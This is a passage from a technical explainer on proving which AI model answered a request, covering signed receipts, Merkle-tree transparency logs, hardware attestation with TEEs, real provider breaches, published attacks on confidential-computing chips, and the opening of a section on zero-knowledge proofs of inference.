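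Outsiders also have to trust the notary, who could help the customer invent a session. The TLSNotary project suggests requiring statements from several independent notaries. This works for a bank balance, which is the same in every session, but a language model may give a different answer each time. The method would still work if the service let the customer fetch a stored answer again. The software is also unfinished. Its developer, PSE, planned a production release for the second half of 2026 and lists support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused.

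A notarised session proves that a particular server sent particular text, including the model name in the metadata. It gives the developer roughly the same evidence as a signed receipt, without the supplier's help. But the developer connects to the router, so the proof doesn't cover what the host sent to the router.

### How a tamper-evident log works

An outsider can't review a supplier's conduct as a whole from receipts scattered among customers. Chueayen (2026) points out in *AI Attestation Receipts* that an independent reviewer also can't confirm what happened from a log that the operator controls. With a tamper-evident log, even people who hold only a few hashes can detect later changes.

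To append a receipt, the log operator hashes it and adds the hash as the next leaf of a Merkle tree. After four receipts with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

$$R_4 = H(H(a,b),\, H(c,d)).$$

The operator then signs the root together with the number of receipts and the time. This signed tree head, a few hundred bytes at most, fixes the content and order of everything logged so far. When two more receipts arrive, the new root is

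$$R_6 = H(R_4,\, H(e,f)).$$

An inclusion proof supplies the hashes for the Merkle-tree check introduced earlier. For the third receipt, these are d, H(a,b) and H(e,f). The customer uses the first two to rebuild $R_4$ and the third to compute $R_6$ from $R_4$, then compares the result with the signed root.

An auditor who saved $R_4$ last week can check whether the operator has altered anything since. The consistency proof here is the single hash H(e,f), which the auditor combines with $R_4$ and compares with the new signed root. The two will not match if the operator has changed or deleted any of the first four receipts. For most pairs of tree sizes the proof needs more hashes, but the number grows only with the height of the tree.

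The proofs stay small for very large logs because each level of the tree halves the number of candidates. For one billion receipts,

$$\lceil \log_2 10^9 \rceil = 30 \text{ hashes}, \qquad 30 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 960 \text{ bytes}.$$

Doubling the log to two billion adds 32 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of that size is about as long.

This helps only if the signed heads leave the operator's machines, since the operator could otherwise rebuild the whole tree with a receipt missing. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which logs signed descriptions of the tools that models call, therefore makes its security guarantee depend on saving and exporting the roots.

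An operator that publishes its heads can still present a split view. It could keep two trees, one with the receipt that a hospital complained about and one without it, and show the first to the hospital and the second to its regulator. Each would get valid inclusion and consistency proofs, and they would discover the trick only by comparing heads. Toraman explains in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* that linking receipts in a signed chain does not solve this either, because the signer can sign two chains that diverge.

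A witness is an independent party that compares log heads on everyone's behalf. It remembers the last head it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. Customers accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are n witnesses and customers require k signatures, two conflicting heads can both be accepted only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat. However, this requirement also makes the log less reliable, because it would stall if two witnesses went offline.

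### From newspaper notices to SCITT

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published the basic idea in 1991. They wanted to prove when a document existed without trusting the timestamping service, so they had the service include in each timestamp a hash of the previous one. Backdating a document would then mean redoing every later timestamp. From 1995, a company they founded printed a weekly hash in the *New York Times*, where nobody could change it unnoticed.

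A simple chain is slow to check. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach replaced it with a tree and described the inclusion and consistency checks that logs use today. They estimated that proving an event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes with a chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree.

Certificate Transparency put public logging into wide use. Browsers rely on certificates to check that a website is genuine, and in 2011 an attacker obtained a false certificate for Google's sites from a Dutch issuer. Engineers at Google responded with public logs of certificates, and the current specification is the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, from 2021. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Issuers take part because Chrome and other browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. AI suppliers face no comparable pressure,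 and one that logs nothing loses few customers.

Birkholz and colleagues generalise the design to any signed statement about a product. Under their standard, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the supplier signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks it against published rules, logs it and returns a signed proof of inclusion. SCITT's term for this proof is "receipt", so an AI receipt registered this way has a second receipt from the log. The standard's examples cover only software supply chains. The IETF's common interface for using such a service, *SCRAPI* (2026), was still a draft in May 2026.

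### Receipts for AI so far

Most AI receipt schemes are prototypes. *Notarized Agents* cites several projects that began in 2025, including Signet and Agent Receipts, which both record the actions of AI agents. Toraman's draft defines a receipt for agent actions that any SCITT service could log, and two independent programs can already check such receipts. AIR's reference software has produced receipts on Amazon's and Google's cloud machines, but Tsyrulnikov rates its maturity as "demonstration" and leaves transparency logs to later versions. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) focuses on whether a service has durably stored a record by the time it confirms a request. If it has not, a crash can erase the record of an answer the customer has already received. The paper presents its system as a source of local evidence, not a public log.

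Phala, a company that runs models on protected hardware, offers receipts commercially. Its documentation page, *Receipt*, describes a signed list of events with hashes of the request and response at several points. The gateway records one hash of the answer as it arrives from the model server and another as it goes to the customer. If the two match, the gateway passed the answer on unchanged. The receipt's "model" field contains only the model name the customer requested. Evidence about the machine that answered is in a separate entry, which customers also have to check.

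In November 2026 someone broke into Phala's systems. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed its protections. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, sending 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but cut the company off after the breach. The largest commercial test of signed AI receipts lost most of its users for reasons largely unrelated to the receipts.

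Miller also shows that public evidence is useful only if people read it. NEAR AI, another provider that uses protected hardware, publishes enough about its software for outsiders to inspect it. The app developer teemoon has reviewed every release since July and warned in August that some of the server's control functions required no password. Teemoon missed two other flaws, which an attacker used in November to reach those functions and run malicious code.

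### Storage cost and guessable prompts

Storing receipts is cheap. An AIR receipt takes up roughly 600 bytes, so a billion of them take up about 600 gigabytes, plus 64 gigabytes for the two billion hashes in the tree. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, this storage costs about $13 a month. At least one party also has to keep the exact prompt and response, because nobody can recover them from a hash. At 8 kilobytes per exchange, the text of a billion exchanges takes up 8 terabytes and costs about $160 a month to store.

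OpenRouter, a large router, handled 250 trillion tokens in a week. If the average request used 10,000 tokens, that would be 25 billion requests, or a billion about every seven hours. With one receipt per request, a year's log would hold 1.3 trillion receipts, and an inclusion proof would need 41 hashes, or 1,312 bytes.

Privacy is the more serious concern, because anyone who sees the hashes in a receipt can test guesses against them, as with an unsalted commitment. Suppose a clinic's software always sends "Summarise the HIV test result for patient" followed by a four-digit number. Someone who sees the hash can try all 10,000 possibilities in well under a second and learn which patient it was. One-word answers are even easier to recover from their hashes.

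A secret salt prevents this, as it does for commitments. Toraman recommends a keyed hash for guessable values, with a key that belongs to the customer's organisation. *AEX* and Tsyrulnikov suggest using the client nonce as the salt. But the receipt contains the nonce, so anyone who sees the whole receipt can include it in each guess. The nonce protects the prompt only from people who do not have the receipt. *AEX* also leaves the nonce out of the hash of an unstreamed answer, so a "yes" or "no" stays guessable unless the response contains something else that is hard to guess, such as a random ID. Keeping the salt out of the receipt is safer, but every authorised auditor then needs a copy of the salt to recompute the hash.

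The supplier can put only the hash of each receipt in the public log. If each receipt contains a long random number, as AIR recommends, outsiders cannot discover its contents by testing guesses against the hash. They can still count the entries and see when they arrived. Anyone who sees the receipts themselves can use the signing key to link those from the same machine. Tsyrulnikov suggests separate keys for different customers if this linking is a concern.

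### What a receipt and a log do not prove

A receipt proves what a supplier asserted, and a log proves that nobody changed the record later. Suppose the host promises the 8-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, runs the 4-bit version and signs a receipt for the 8-bit one. The signature, the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures are all valid, even though the receipt is false. Tsyrulnikov makes this limit explicit by classifying every field in AIR. The time, the model name and the receipt number rest on the signer's word alone. A customer can recompute the hashes of the request and response from her own copies. She can also compare the model hash with the one the developer published, but a match does not show which file the host ran.

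The log may also be incomplete. A customer notices immediately when an answer arrives without a receipt, but an auditor who reads only the log does not. Numbering the receipts helps a little, since a gap reveals a missing one. But a dishonest supplier can number only the receipts it chooses to log, and AIR's counter restarts whenever the software does. A customer who holds a receipt can demand an inclusion proof, and if the log's operator promised to include the receipt but cannot produce the proof, the failure is visible. Comparing the log with invoices can also reveal missing receipts. If a supplier bills for a million requests but has logged 950,000 receipts, 50,000 requests are unaccounted for.

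Defenders of receipts reply that a signed false statement still creates liability. Without a receipt, the host can say that the customer edited the answer, that the router changed the model, or that the product name meant something else that week. A receipt commits the host to a specific claim, which a re-run of the open weights, an employee's testimony or a conflicting receipt from another supplier might disprove. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about their logs: "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable."

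How much signed receipts deter cheating depends on the chance that a false one is exposed. At the March 2026 prices that Fang and colleagues reported, a reseller that bills for Claude Opus 4.6 but serves Qwen3.5-9B saves about five cents on a request with 10,000 input tokens. If one false receipt in 100,000 is exposed, each exposure has to cost the reseller about $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A large cloud company could easily lose more than that, because customers would doubt every other receipt signed with the same key. An anonymous reseller can close its website and open another under a new name. Receipts therefore deter unofficial resellers, where Zhang and colleagues found the clearest signs of substitution, far less than they deter suppliers with a reputation and assets to lose.

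## Proving what ran with hardware attestation

A receipt would be stronger evidence if the host could not sign a false one. Hardware attestation tries to ensure this by keeping the signing key from the host. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the people who operate the machine, and only the program inside can use the signing key. The processor also issues an attestation, a statement of which software the TEE has loaded, signed with a key built into the chip. If that software signs only answers it computed with the weights named in the receipt, a valid receipt shows which model ran.

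Companies mostly sell this technology for privacy, because the same isolation stops the host from reading prompts. But a service can keep every prompt secret and still answer with a cheaper model, so customers need extra evidence to prove which model answered.

### One attested request, step by step

Suppose the developer's host runs DeepSeek V4 Flash on a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, which do most of the model's arithmetic.

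The host first starts a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the host's software cannot read. Intel calls its version of the technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. During start-up, each stage measures the next, which means hashing it before running it, and adds the result to a protected register:

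$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}},\, H(\text{component})).$$

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. If the host loads a modified operating system, the register's final value differs from the expected one, and nothing the modified system does later can make the two match.

The processor's protection does not automatically extend to the GPU, which is a separate device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two solutions: use a GPU with its own TEE, or have the processor's TEE take control of an ordinary GPU as an extension of itself. NVIDIA's H100 has its own TEE. In confidential mode, it exchanges only encrypted data with the virtual machine and signs a separate statement about its firmware and settings. One important setting is whether debugging is off, because a debugging tool could read the GPU's memory or alter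 a computation.

The customer's software now sends a nonce and asks for evidence. On the Intel processor, TDX firmware collects the measurements and a protected Intel program signs them. *Remote Attestation*, from the model developer Cohere, documents two ways to check such evidence for the company's Model Vault Encrypted service. If the server has an AMD processor, a program on the customer's side checks the evidence, with help from an NVIDIA service for the GPU. If it has an Intel processor, Intel's Trust Authority service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes.

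A measurement is only a hash, so the customer needs a published reference value to compare it with. Cohere publishes these values in signed releases and makes the software open source and reproducible, so that anyone can compile the code and get the same measurement. This is unusual. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for attested inference, examined six earlier systems and found none that let an outsider rebuild the entire running service and confirm its measurement. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré acknowledge a similar gap in their own demonstration. It ran on Microsoft Azure virtual machines that used closed-source code, so users still had to trust Microsoft.

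Matching software still doesn't prove which model ran, because start-up measurements often leave out the weights, which a serving program typically loads later from a disk or over the network. *OpenPcc* describes measurements of the firmware, operating system and application code. Cohere's list also includes the GPU's firmware and driver. It has no separate entry for the weights, although its "inference workload" entry may include them.

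Two methods are commonly used to close this gap. The measured program can hash the weights as it loads them and put the hash in every receipt. At an assumed speed of 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte file takes 70 seconds at each start-up. Alternatively, the measured configuration can contain the Merkle root of a read-only disk that holds the weights, and the operating system checks each block when reading it. Either way, the measured software must also fix the other parts of the model version, such as the number format, conversation template and sampling rule.

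Next, the program needs a key that customers can connect to this particular machine. It generates a key pair inside the TEE and never releases the private half. An attestation has a free field that the program can fill before the processor signs, and *OpenPcc* puts a hash of the nonce and the public key there. The host can't substitute its own key, because the hash would no longer match.

The model then runs, and the program signs a receipt for the answer. The complete evidence has this structure:

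$$\text{attestation} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m,\, d), \qquad d = H(n,\, pk),$$

$$\text{receipt} = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(h_W,\, h_x,\, h_y).$$

Here m stands for the software measurements, n for the nonce, and pk and sk for the public and private keys made inside the TEE. The receipt contains hashes of the weights ($h_W$), the input ($h_x$) and the output ($h_y$). A verifier uses the chip's signature to check the software and the public key, then uses that key to check the answer.

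Before it sends a prompt, the client in the *OpenPcc* prototype verifies the signature on Intel's token, compares the measurements and settings with its policy, and recomputes the hash that links the key to the machine. The policy accepts processors with out-of-date firmware, which is risky once researchers have published attacks on older versions. A customer who wants proof of the model also has to check the receipt after the answer arrives.

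*OpenPcc* does not produce such a receipt. It uses the key made inside the TEE to set up encryption, so the customer and the machine share a secret. The customer can be confident that the answer came from the attested machine, but because she holds the secret too, she could have forged the encrypted answer herself, just as she could forge a saved web session. To convince a third party, she needs a signature made with a key she does not hold.

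### Where the evidence often has gaps

An attestation of software proves nothing about a particular answer unless the weights and the answer are tied to it. A host can exploit each missing link differently:

| What the evidence leaves out | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Load a cheaper model into the approved software |
| Link between the signing key and the machine | Show a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another |
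| Hash of the answer | Attach a valid attestation to an answer that another model wrote |
| Hash of the input | Pass off an answer to a different or altered question |
| Attestation of the machine behind a gateway | Run an attested gateway that forwards requests to an unprotected server |

The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* tests services for some of these gaps every day. In a May 2026 snapshot, only one of its 22 entries passed every automated check, though several failed only because a server timed out or no longer offered the model. Other failures were more serious. NEAR AI's gateway had no list of permitted software, so it would accept any up-to-date TDX machine, whatever program it ran. Phala's verification tool read tokens from Intel and NVIDIA without checking their signatures.

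The registry also records that on 5 May 2026, a client for NEAR AI's live service asked for DeepSeek-V3.1 and got Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from a different company. The client caught the switch by comparing the model name it requested with the one the service reported. This check would have missed the switch if the service had reported a false name, which is why the weights need a hash.

Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid most of these gaps by putting the entire claim into a single attestation. Their system, PAL\*M, performs property attestation, which reports how an operation, its inputs and its outputs are related. For a chat, the protected machine hashes the model and the question, runs the model, hashes the answer, and adds all the hashes to the attestation before the Intel program signs it. A regulator who took no part in the exchange can check the result later. This requires reference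 values for the hashes but not access to the weights, so the method also suits closed models.

PAL\*M can attest a test score too, which would help an auditor connect a committed model version to published results. Test and training data may not fit into protected memory, and programs often read the records in random order. The system therefore uses a multiset hash, which combines the hashes of individual records with an operation like addition, so their order doesn't matter. The designers checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for flaws. That analysis covers the exchange of messages and assumes that the chips are secure.

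### What attested inference costs

Inside the GPU, the model computes on unencrypted data, so the arithmetic runs at normal speed. The delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU, including the short instructions that start each computation. A small model spends less time on each computation, so this delay takes up a larger share of its total time.

This explains why published figures vary so widely. In *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*, running unmodified PyTorch code in a TEE made inference 1.87 times slower. The paper's prototype, TEEChat, reduced these transfers and added only 1% latency for models with more than 30 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues give more detailed results from the same project. The 2026 figures come from *OpenPcc*, which used a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor.

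| Design | Hardware | Workload | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted PyTorch | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | Not specified | 1.87 times slower |
| TEEChat | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | Models above 30 billion parameters | 1% latency |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 3 billion parameters, 4–16 requests at once | About 28.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 8 billion parameters, 4–16 requests at once | About 4.6% |
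| *OpenPcc* | H100, Intel TDX | 8 billion parameters, 1–64 requests at once | Median 6.73% longer wait for the first token; 3.78% slower generation after that |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Common operations, with property attestation | Under 11% |

Studies report different overheads on busy servers. Biderman and colleagues found that the overhead rose significantly at 32 or more simultaneous requests. In *OpenPcc*, it fell below 1% at 64 requests with long prompts. The two tests used different processors and prompt lengths, so a host should measure the overhead on its own workload before relying on either result.

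All of these tests used the H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, and *OpenPcc* used only one. They don't establish the overhead on newer chips or for a model spread over many GPUs. Security is also less certain with multiple GPUs, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the GPU as a single device and leave the connections between GPUs out of their analysis.

Obtaining an attestation takes much longer than checking one. In *OpenPcc*, collecting the evidence and getting Intel's token took about two seconds, while the client's checks took 1.53 milliseconds. A host can reuse the token until it expires, so if N requests share one token, the average cost per request is

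$$\frac{2{,}032}{N} + 1.53 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

A single request has the full two-second delay. The average delay per request falls to 21.9 milliseconds with 100 requests and 3.6 milliseconds with 1,000. This is a good reason to attest a signing key once and use it to sign individual answers, instead of requesting a new attestation for each answer.

Hosts without confidential GPUs have a slower option. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, let an ordinary GPU do the heavy work while a TEE on the processor checks the results. Most of the work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If the GPU claims that AB = C, the TEE picks a random vector r and tests whether

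$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

For matrices with n rows and columns, the test takes roughly n² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes n³. If each entry of r is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong C passes one test with probability at most one half. The chance that it passes 20 tests with fresh vectors is at most about one in a million. Real models produce rounding errors, so the system needs a version of the test that tolerates small differences.

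With prompts of 6,000 tokens, this design produced the first token 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running the protected computation entirely on the processor. It was about 100 times faster than zkLLM, which uses zero-knowledge proofs. The design does not hide the prompt or the weights from the GPU, so it is better suited to customers who want a correct computation than to those who want privacy.

### Who offers it and what customers can check

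Attested inference is commercially available, but it is a small part of the market. Miller estimates that TEE-based hosts handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic. Several of these hosts, including Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil, sell mainly to customers who want privacy. Venice resells access to TEE-based machines. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles some requests from Apple devices, and Google has a similar service called Private AI Compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have published designs, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

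Customers can check quite different things. In the table below, the entries for Apple and Google follow *OpenPcc*, and those for NEAR AI and Tinfoil follow the May snapshot of *Is private inference real yet?*:

| Service | What outsiders can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Processor, GPU and software, against signed releases that anyone can rebuild | The documentation does not mention a separate hash of the weights |
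| NEAR AI | Processor, GPU, software configuration and the link to the encryption key | The check on the machine behind the gateway failed |
| Phala | The gateway's attestation, a signed receipt and a reference to the session with the machine that answered | The receipt's model field repeats the name the customer requested |
| Tinfoil | The attested configuration; an audit found that settings the operator controls could not affect prompts | The automated checks could not confirm any layer |
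| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The software images Apple runs, through a public log | Apple makes the chips, issues their certificates and runs the service |
| Google Private AI Compute | Attestation of the machine | Google publishes neither the programs nor their source code |

Cohere attaches a certificate to every response, which an application can check automatically. Cohere describes it as proof of the policy, processor, GPU and software, and does not mention a hash of the answer. Unless the certificate contains such a hash, the customer can show which environment the service used but cannot prove to someone else that a particular answer came from it.

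When several suppliers are involved, the customer has to know which machine each attestation describes. Phala's *Private Inference* offers one attestation format for models on its own machines and on those of other providers, including NEAR AI, Tinfoil and Chutes, so the customer needs only one verification program. But if she checks the gateway and not the machine behind it, she trusts the gateway's software to have checked the other provider's evidence properly. The gateway in *OpenPcc* requires less trust because it forwards encrypted requests and lets the client check the final machine.

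An ordinary router cannot work that way if it has to read or edit prompts. The host's receipt then covers only the text that the router sent, even if the host is perfectly attested. The developer therefore also needs the router's signed record of its edits, as in *AEX*.

### Three failures in November 2026

Late in 2026, the security company Dragos reported on an experiment lasting several months. Its researchers sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing fake login details for a cloud account. If anyone tried the details, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), at least three providers showed signs of leaks, and OpenRouter removed three providers from its service.

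One of the three was apparently Phala, whose breached server was running in the developer mode mentioned earlier. Miller traces the intrusion to a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area and concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned that production traffic was passing through software left in a developer mode.

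The May registry had found a related weakness. Every Phala model available through the gateway RedPill ran on a developer version of the operating system, and a start-up script let the operator log in to the protected machine. With that access, the operator could replace the model or misuse the signing key, so the machine's receipts would deserve no more trust than the operator's signature. The hardware had measured the operating system and the script correctly, so a client that accepted only production versions of the operating system would have refused to connect.

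In a separate incident in June, a flaw in Phala's cloud service had let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to some customers' protected machines, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). The script may have read passwords and other secrets after the machines decrypted them.

NEAR AI's failure was different because the vulnerable program, SGLang, was inside the TEE. SGLang is a widely used open-source tool for serving models. The app developer teemoon had warned that it had control functions that required no password. One of these functions updates a model's weights, and a flaw in it let the attacker run code. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let the attacker reach SGLang's control functions between 6 and 8 November.

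NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the attacker could have watched requests on the affected server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, which ran outside the TEE. The company notes that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the protected software.

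The same limit applies to proving which model ran. NEAR AI describes stolen and exposed data but does not report altered answers. Still, an attacker who can run code inside the TEE could replace the weights or sign false receipts without changing the start-up measurements. A measurement identifies the software that started but does not show whether it has flaws. Customers need some assurance that this software cannot change the model later, or at least that it records a new hash whenever it does.

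The third case involved Venice's end-to-end encryption, which should have stopped Venice from reading conversations that it passes to protected machines. The customer's program sends a public key with each request, and the machine uses the key to encrypt its answer. However, the key travelled in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time. Someone who controlled the server could have inserted a different key and read the answer. Miller credits the discovery to KTibow, a security researcher who traces which providers serve the models that other companies resell.

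This privacy flaw also weakens evidence about what the model wrote. Someone who can decrypt an answer can edit it and re-encrypt it for the customer. The customer cannot detect the change unless the protected machine has signed the original.

Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw. A serious mistake can therefore remain in public code even when people read it. Professional reviews are scarce, and the only one Miller knows of for this group of providers is a 2025 audit of dstack, the shared software beneath the systems of Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. He also found no programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws in these providers' private inference services.

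### Attacks on the chips' protection

Attestation also fails if someone can extract the hardware key or make the processor sign a false measurement. In that case, every later check passes. Researchers published several such attacks in 2025 and 2026:

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extraction of keys from Intel and AMD systems, and false attestations for NVIDIA GPUs |
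| DDRop, September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Under $200 | False attestations on Intel TDX, and interference with protected machines on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior, September 2026 | Control of the server's software | None | Reading and changing protected memory on AMD SEV-SNP, and false attestations |

Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix developed the TEE.fail attack. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers, whereas Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks published shortly before it, worked on the older DDR4. In some cases the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They could then run an AI model without protection and still present evidence that it was running on a confidential NVIDIA GPU. CyberInsider reports that the equipment cost under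 $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack that takes three minutes.

AMD said it did not plan a fix, because SEV-SNP is not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel took a similar position, according to Particle News. The researchers knew of no one who had used the attack outside a laboratory.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness. The processors can confirm that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. The researchers made the processor accept old data as current, which let them change the measurements that a TDX machine reports. A machine under an attacker's control could therefore pass as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that the researchers demonstrated some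 of the other results, such as reading a victim's memory, only in TDX's default mode.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that requires no physical access. A malicious operator who controls an AMD server's software can read or change protected memory and produce attestations that verify correctly. In principle, a manufacturer can fix a software attack with an update. An attestation includes the version of the security firmware, so customers should reject old versions once a fix is available.

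How much the physical attacks matter depends on who might cheat. In many uses of confidential computing, the customer fears a dishonest employee or an intruder, and locked doors offer some protection against both. When a customer wants to verify which model ran, the main suspect is the host, which may own the building and the server. If a host saved a tenth of a cent per request by serving a 4-bit version, it would recover the cost of $1,000 in attack equipment after a million requests. A single stolen key might also let it produce attestations for unprotected machines until the manufacturer revoked the key.

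The risk is lower if the host rents its servers from a large cloud company. The host then controls the software but not the building, so it would need help from someone at the cloud company, which has little to gain from the substitution and would risk its reputation. Mior shows that this separation is not a complete defence, because anyone who controls the server's underlying software can carry out that attack. But a customer who rents only a virtual machine normally doesn't control that software.

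Research designs usually exclude these attacks from their security claims. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and *OpenPcc* leaves it to manufacturers to address attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. Their guarantees therefore hold against a host that can change its software but cannot break or physically tamper with the chip's protection.

### A checklist for judging an attestation

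1. Verify the signatures on both the processor's and the GPU's evidence, and confirm that they answer a fresh nonce.
2. Reject machines with debugging enabled, developer software or outdated security firmware. Confirm that the GPU is in confidential mode.
3. Compare every software measurement with a published value, preferably one that an independent party has reproduced from source code.
4. Find the hash of the weights and compare it with the version named in the contract. Check that the measured configuration fixes the number format, template and sampling rule.
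5. Find out whether anyone can log in to the machine or replace the weights after start-up.
6. Confirm that the attestation covers the public key that verifies the receipt.
7. Recompute the receipt's input and output hashes from your own copies. If a router edited the text, get its signed record of the changes.
8. Make sure that the evidence covers the machine that ran the model as well as the gateway.
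9. Ask who has physical access to the server and whether they would profit from a substitution.
10. Save the attestation, certificates, reference values and receipt together, because tokens expire within minutes and a dispute may begin months later.

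## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the supplier commits to its weights once, then sends a proof with each answer. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary arithmetic, without having to trust a chip. Hardware attestation does require that trust, and it stops working once someone extracts a chip's signing key or makes the processor report false measurements. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduced a prototype called FlashProve, proposes these proofs as a defence against routers that secretly substitute a model and attackers who tamper with its output.

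### The exact claim

Let C be the supplier's public commitment, x the input, y the output, and $M_W$ the function that the model computes with weights W. The supplier is the prover and claims to know weights W such that

$$W \text{ opens } C \quad\text{and}\quad M_W(x) = y.$$

"W opens C" means that W, together with any secret salt, produces the published commitment C. Cryptographers call the secret W the witness. The customer is the verifier and sees only C, x, y and the proof.

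The proof must show that the prover knows suitable weights, because a proof that such weights exist would establish very little. In principle, countless files match a given 32-byte hash, even though nobody can find a second one. So for almost any y, some file probably exists that matches C and makes the model output y.

*NanoZK* (2026), a proof design for language models, lists the three properties a zero-knowledge proof must have. Completeness means that an honest supplier's proof passes the check. Soundness means that a supplier with a false claim has only a negligible probability of producing a proof that passes. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about W except that the claim is true. The proof may still reveal the model's structure, which the verifier may need in order to know what function $M_W$ is. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) kept the weights private in *Verifiable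 evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* but acknowledged that their proofs leak the general architecture.

### Turning the model into integers

Proof systems usually work in a finite field. For a prime p, this can be the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at p like hours on a clock. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses p = 2,130,706,433, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on ordinary hardware.

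Weights are usually fractions, so the supplier first has to convert them to whole numbers. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this by quantization, storing the whole numbers with a shared scale as in the 8-bit file described earlier. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.31 becomes 31. Multiplying two of these numbers also multiplies their scales, so the model has to rescale and round the result before the next step, and the proof must cover that rounding too.

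A proof could instead imitate floating-point arithmetic, the format most models use, but every operation would need extra checks on exponents and rounding. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving one block of a 48-block model for a single token would take 33.87 hours in floating point, whereas the integer version took 95.46 seconds.

Wrapping around creates a security problem. In the field with p = 101, a cheating supplier could claim that 60 + 50 is 9, and the equation would hold. Large models come close to wrapping around, since a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about a quarter of Solberg's p. Sable therefore enforces bounds on the numbers in every equation, so any equation that holds in the field also holds for ordinary integers.

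### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose the supplier multiplies

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and claims}\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here C is a matrix, not the commitment. A verifier can check the claim without repeating the multiplication by multiplying both sides by the vector r = (1, 2). On the left side, Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and A(17, 23) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). On the right side, Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143), so the two agree. If the supplier changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the check fails.

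But a supplier that knows the vector in advance can pass the check with a false C. If it replaces the second row of C with (45, 49), then 45 + 2 × 49 is still 143. The vector (1, 3) would expose the false row, because the correct row gives 193 and the false one gives 192. So the verifier has to choose r at random after the supplier has fixed C.

The size of the field determines how often a false C gets through. Suppose one row of C contains errors $d_1$ and $d_2$, at least one of them non-zero. The row passes only if

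$$d_1 r_1 + d_2 r_2 = 0.$$

If $d_2$ is non-zero, then for each choice of $r_1$ exactly one value of $r_2$ satisfies the equation. The false row therefore passes with probability 1/p, about one in two billion in Solberg's field. The same argument works for longer rows. One test is enough with such a large field, but the 0-or-1 version in Chen and colleagues' hardware design needs repeating.

### How sumcheck avoids reading the matrices

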